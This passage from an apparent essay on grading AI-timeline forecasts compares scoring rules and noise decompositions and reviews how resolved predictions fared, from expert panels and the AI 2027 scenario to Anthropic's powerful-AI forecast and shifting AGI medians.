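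The constant hazard prior loses 2.0 fewer bits than the uniform prior if the milestone arrives in year 3, and 2.1 more if it arrives in year 30. If those were the only two possibilities, year 3 would need slightly more than an even chance for the constant hazard to be the better choice. The constant hazard does better if the milestone arrives in the first 16 years and worse from year 17 to year 50. Its largest advantage over those 50 years is 2.3 bits, in year 1, and its largest disadvantage is 5.1 bits, in year 50. After year 50 it does better again, because the uniform prior gives those years no probability and so its loss is infinite.

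Averaging the two priors equally limits the loss to 4.3 bits if year 3 is right and 6.3 bits if year 30 is. As with the mixture of experts' forecasts, the loss is never more than one bit above that of the better prior.

A forecaster can use the same score before the milestone arrives, by scoring the probability each prior gave to it not having arrived yet. After ten years without arrival, the uniform prior's penalty is 0.3 bits, because it gave that outcome a probability of 80%. The constant hazard's penalty is 1.5 bits, because it gave 35%. Ten uneventful years are therefore moderate evidence for the uniform prior over a 10% hazard, by a ratio of 2.3 to 1.

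### A score that counts near misses

The logarithmic score does not depend on how close a wrong forecast came. Suppose the milestone arrives in year 10 and two forecasters each gave that year 5%. They get the same score even if one put the remaining 95% on year 9 and the other put it on year 30.

The ranked probability score accounts for how far a forecast is from the actual year of arrival. Let F(k) be the total probability of arrival by the end of year k. Ideally, F(k) would be 0 in each year before the milestone arrives and 1 from the year of arrival onward. The score is the sum of the squared gaps between F(k) and those ideal values. In the example, the forecaster who favoured year 9 gets 0.9 and the one who favoured year 30 gets 18. When someone puts all their probability on a single year, the score equals the number of years they miss by.

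| Prior | Log score, year 3 | Log score, year 30 | Ranked score, year 3 | Ranked score, year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 50 years | 5.6 | 5.6 | 14.3 | 4.6 |
| Constant 10% hazard | 3.6 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 16.1 |
| Equal mixture | 4.3 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 8.8 |

The uniform prior now does well if the milestone arrives in year 30, because most of the prior's probability lies within 20 years of that date, and badly if the milestone arrives in year 3. Near-term weighting again gains about as much in the early case as it loses in the late one, 11.5 points each way.

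The ranked score needs a final year if the forecast gives any probability to "never". A 20% probability of "never" leaves a gap of at least 0.2 in every year after the milestone arrives, which would otherwise add at least 0.04 a year to the score forever. The score also treats a five-year miss as equally serious whether the wait was 5 years or 50, unless the forecaster measures time on a log scale. The ranked score is usually more informative for a milestone that matters mainly because people must prepare for it, since a forecast that misses by one year is nearly as useful as an exact one. The logarithmic score is better at exposing a forecaster who wrongly ruled out a year.

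### Bias, information and noise

Scores show how wrong a set of forecasts was but not why. Satopää and colleagues built a model that splits the error into three parts. In the model, an event happens if the sum of all relevant signals, past and future, is above zero. Each forecaster sees some of those signals, misses others and picks up irrelevant ones. Bias is the average difference between the forecaster's reading and the true sum. Information is the part of the reading that varies with the true sum, and noise is the part that varies independently of it.

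Their example asks a forecaster for the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. Someone who knows nothing about the tosses should always answer 25%. Someone who sees the first toss should answer 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and all the variation in those answers comes from information. Suppose another forecaster hears the results of two tosses, doesn't realize that one of them is irrelevant to the game, and answers 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. The average answer is still 25%, so there is no bias. The variance of the answers is 0.1875, of which only 0.0625 comes from covariance with the outcome and the other 0.125 is noise.

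The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The person who knows nothing scores 0.1875, and the one who sees the first toss scores 0.125. The noisy forecaster has as much information as the person who sees the first toss but scores 0.25, worse than the person who knows nothing. Pulling each noisy answer two thirds of the way back to 25% lowers the score to 0.167. A prior improves a noisy estimate of an AI date in the same way.

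Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of participants forecast questions such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. For forecasts made 30 days before each question closed, the researchers estimated that removing all noise would cut ordinary forecasters' Brier scores by about 50%, removing all bias would cut them by about 25%, and perfect information would account for the remaining 25%.

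A short training course meant to correct biases improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Working in teams reduced both bias and noise and improved forecasters' information. The best forecasters were less noisy than everyone else. In the model, overconfidence counts as noise because random variation in how someone reads the evidence makes their probabilities too extreme.

These proportions may not carry over to AI milestones. Every question in the analysis had a yes-or-no answer and stayed open for at most 180 days, so forecasters could learn from frequent results. Someone who forecasts a date decades away gets no such feedback, so a mistaken assumption can go uncorrected until then. The questions also covered unrelated subjects, whereas AI forecasters often rely on the same few trends, so an error in one trend affects all their forecasts.

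*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a follow-up study by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. That gain is limited when forecasters rely on the same data. Suppose ten people extend the same time-horizon trend, and each estimate has the variance of 0.49 used above, half from personal judgement and half from errors in the shared measurements. Averaging cuts the personal half to a tenth of its size but leaves the shared half unchanged, so the variance falls only to about 0.27.

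## What resolved forecasts show about errors in each direction

Averaging forecasts can't reveal a mistake shared by forecasters who rely on the same data, but the outcome can. Resolved forecasts should therefore show whether people who gave the next few years extra weight did better than people who didn't. The comparison is harder because a forecast that is too early is proved wrong when its date passes, while one that is too late isn't proved wrong until the milestone arrives.

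Suppose five people forecast 2020, 2030, 2040, 2050 and 2060 for a milestone that arrives in 2040. Their errors balance, but at the end of 2039 only two forecasts have failed, and both were too early. The two late forecasts fail when the milestone arrives the next year. Until a milestone is reached, every failed forecast of its date was too early, whatever the forecasters' actual bias.

A list of milestones already reached is biased in the opposite direction, because it leaves out the ones that are taking longer. If forecasters give each of ten milestones a median wait of ten years and three arrive within four years, the list at that point includes only those three, all of which came sooner than the median forecast.

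Questions about a fixed date avoid both problems. The best score on a test at the end of 2025 has a definite value whether progress was fast or slow. Most such questions about AI concern test scores, so the best evidence is about tests rather than milestones such as AI being able to do any remote job.

### Panels that expected slower progress

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them subject experts and others superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, that have resolved. Four of the 38 concerned AI's performance in mathematics, academic knowledge and reading.

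| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

More weight on near-term years would have helped here. Even a constant hazard of 5% a year would have implied about a 14% chance of an Olympiad gold by July 2025. But the same progress in language models produced all four results, so they are weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be.

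The panel underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Its superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and its experts expected $3.50, but the price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

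A simple rule that extended the current trend beat the individual forecasters, and the group's median forecast didn't clearly beat the rule. Part of the rule's success came from questions about quantities that change slowly, but the result still suggests that some AI forecasts were too late because forecasters ignored trends that were already visible.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the regular panel that the institute now runs in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They found that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies predict. There is also a lot of variation around the panel's medians, about half of it from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

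In late 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Later scores may be lower because the problem set changes over time, but the institute says the question can't resolve below 33%.

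The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the forecast of 14% amounted to about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added two to those that some AI could already solve. The panel expected slower progress than occurred, but a difference of three problems can't show how much slower.

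In spring 2026, the panel predicted the longest software task that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert expected it to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The experts' figure implies a doubling about every 216 days, slower than METR's 196-day trend since 2019, although METR measured that trend at 50% success. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that 18 days after the survey opened, METR added a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, slightly less than the 3.4 hours the median expert had expected by the end of December.

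### Errors both ways in forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who expect AI soon should be less likely to predict milestones too late. One test of this is a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through the website AI Digest, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. In the last column of this table, a number above 1 means the change was larger than they expected.

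| Measure | At the time of forecast | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome | Actual change / forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
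| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

These forecasters were close on two of the five tests, expected too little progress on two and expected too much on one. Some underestimated progress on Cybench because they didn't extend its trend, and others because they thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 model had already reached 71.7% around the time of the survey, and progress from there was little more than half of what the forecasters expected.

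Revenue forecasts had the largest error, and extending the trend wouldn't have corrected it. The starting figure was out of date, since the companies were already earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the updated figure. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

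The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. They did better on the ratings for cybersecurity and for models' ability to act independently, giving 60% and 65% chances to increases that also happened.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made slightly less accurate short-term forecasts than people who expected them later, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI notes that two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what the tests measure. Accurate short-term forecasts therefore don't show that a forecaster's AGI date is right.

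### Dates that came too soon

The best-documented case of slower progress than predicted is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace.

That figure depends on how the project combined the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The project thought these seven deserved less weight because they reveal little about capabilities.

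The accuracy of individual predictions varies just as much. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the project's model that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the project's published graph, which contained an error.

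In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its grade for actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as its working figure. Part of the increase came from dropping old predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an AI that the leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers would arrive in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60%.

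A pace below 100% doesn't prove that the project's probabilities were too early. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team tried to write down what it thought was most likely, which is closer to a mode than a median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when drafting began and 2028 at publication, and Lifland's was 2031. By their own forecasts, AGI was more likely than not to arrive later than in the scenario.

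Short-term public predictions have mostly erred by expecting progress too soon. The LessWrong writer jessicata collected and graded eleven predictions about 2025, of which eight expected too much and one too little. One gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open question in mathematics, during 2025. Murphy and colleagues' median expert also gave 60%, but for AI solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2040. Another of the eleven predicted a score of 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam, where the best score at the end of the year was about 37%. But the sample is skewed, as jessicata acknowledges, because people who publish striking short-term predictions tend to expect rapid progress.

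Some predictions for 2026 were close. Peter Wildeford thought a fully operational one-gigawatt data centre was very likely before the middle of the year. He narrowly missed, as Epoch AI's September ranking put the largest at about 946 megawatts. Julian Schrittwieser expected models to work independently for eight hours by mid-2026. METR's results support his prediction at a 50% success rate, but not at 80%.

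Forecasts that cover a whole sequence of events are less open to this selection, because forecasters can't choose only the striking ones. Kokotajlo, who is known for predicting early dates, wrote one in 2021 that ran to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with getting most of it right. Among the exceptions, two events happened earlier than he predicted. The United States limited chip exports in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022 instead of 2025. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that didn't happen.

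### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on their own. Amodei also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Graders judged the code prediction false in September 2025. According to Anthropic, AI wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, so even at Anthropic the prediction was at least eight months early.

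Ryan Greenblatt's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research) makes Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI testable. He inferred that such an AI could do virtually all AI research without people, most remote scientific work and the vast majority of remote office jobs. He gave that a 6% chance by early 2027, and would count the forecast as clearly wrong if AI obviously can't do any of the three by the start of July 2027.

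Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. On that reading, a failed prediction would favour his forecast by 94 to 50, or about 1.9 to 1, while a successful one would favour Anthropic's by about 8 to 1. A single failure is therefore modest evidence against Anthropic's method, though Greenblatt argues that the company should still acknowledge the failure and revise its view.

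As of early October 2026, the forecast window has only just begun. Greenblatt worked backwards from March 2027 to set earlier markers for the forecast. If it was on track, research engineers using AI would work 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times as fast by June and 5 times as fast by September. In the AI Futures Project's summer update, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding 2 times as fast, close to the March marker. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 times in April, which would be ahead of schedule, but people tend to overestimate such gains. If Kokotajlo is right, progress is well behind what the forecast requires.

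Greenblatt's own forecasts of test results erred the other way, predicting slower progress than occurred. In late 2025, he extended METR's time-horizon trend to about 16 hours at 50% success, and three hours at 80%, by the end of 2026. METR's results reached both levels by May. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

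Greenblatt's main mistake was underestimating AI on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected AI's time horizon on them to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now estimates 20 times. An AI can write its own tests for such work and keep correcting its mistakes. Its judgment on less clear-cut work has improved more slowly, and he estimates that its horizon on typical tasks inside AI companies is a third to a half as long as on METR's.

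### How far published medians have moved

Nobody can score an AGI date before AGI arrives, so the next best evidence is how forecasters have revised their own dates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists its authors' medians for AGI. The first two entries for Kokotajlo are rough reconstructions from other probabilities he gave at the time.

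| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Over about four years, Lifland's median moved 29 years earlier. In 2021 he had deliberately made his forecast later because he thought people who work on AI safety were more likely than others to expect AI soon. He moved his median ten years earlier in 2022 after underestimating progress on MATH and MMLU, two of the tests that surprised the tournament panel. His later moves back towards 2035 came from corrections to the project's model and from evidence that AI tools helped programmers less than he had thought.

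In the first quarter of 2026 the direction changed again, and Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. None of these revisions shows which date was right. If AGI arrives in 2050, for example, Lifland's 2022 forecast will have been the most accurate of those listed for him.

Some news reports have exaggerated how much forecasts were revised. In early 2026, several newspapers compared the old scenario's most likely year, 2027, with the project's new median dates, which made the delay look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

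Lifland also has one case where choosing a later date than the model's seems to have helped. The project's 2025 model gave December 2028 as the median for a superhuman coder, a stricter milestone than the automated coder. He chose 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes, and now thinks that date looks more accurate. The model contained mistakes, and correcting them moved his dates later. He is also adjusting the current model's dates later, but by less, because he considers that model better tested.

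The project now makes all its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow AI down and a milestone doesn't arrive by the forecast date, that will no longer clearly show that the forecast was wrong, so the project's future forecasts will be harder to grade.

Surveys of larger groups have moved much less. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports Müller and Bostrom's own poll and several older ones. In a poll that Donald Michie reported in 1973, 67 computer scientists estimated how long it would take to develop computers with adult human intelligence. Only 1% chose ten years, 17% chose 20, 19% chose 50 and 25% chose longer. The dates up to 50 years have now passed, while the longer ones remain open. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth, 41% of those who answered thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every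 aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

| Survey | Milestone | Year for an even chance | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 | 39 years |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 | 27 years |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 | 24 years |
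| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 | 18 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work, at up to five times the human cost | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 years |

Müller and Bostrom noticed a version of Platt's rule in which the usual wait is about 25 years instead of 30. Three of the five waits fit that pattern, but the milestones differ too much to show a clear trend. The last row needs adjusting because its experts gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Including the other 20% moves the date with a 50% chance to about 2057.

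In 2020, Lifland's median for "weakly general AI", a lower bar than AGI, was 2041. Forecasters on Metaculus expected it much earlier in July 2026, when the site showed August 2028 for that milestone and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

### Test scores and broad milestones

Forecasts that put a milestone too late are mostly about test scores, while those that put it too early are mostly about broad claims, such as AI replacing half of office jobs. Part of this gap reflects a real difference in ability, because AI does best on work with checkable answers. Revenue is an exception, because it measures use outside the laboratory but still grew faster than even optimistic forecasters expected.

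The rest of the difference could come from the sampling problem. Nobody can yet show that a forecast of 2060 for full automation of remote work was too late, so even unbiased forecasters would have a record containing only errors from predicting too early. Putting more weight on near-term years would have improved many forecasts of test scores, though following the trend would have achieved much of the same improvement. For broad milestones, the record can only show how much accuracy forecasters lost by expecting arrival in years that have since passed without it.

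An early median has so far counted only slightly against forecasters who stayed uncertain. At the end of 2022, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, and Lifland's latest was 2050. Assuming a constant hazard, those medians imply a 54% chance of four years without AGI for Kokotajlo and 90% for Lifland. Reaching the end of 2026 without AGI would favour Lifland's forecast by only about 1.7 to 1, even though the medians were 23 years apart. If someone had been 90% sure of AGI by then, the same outcome would favour Lifland's forecast over theirs by 9 to 1.
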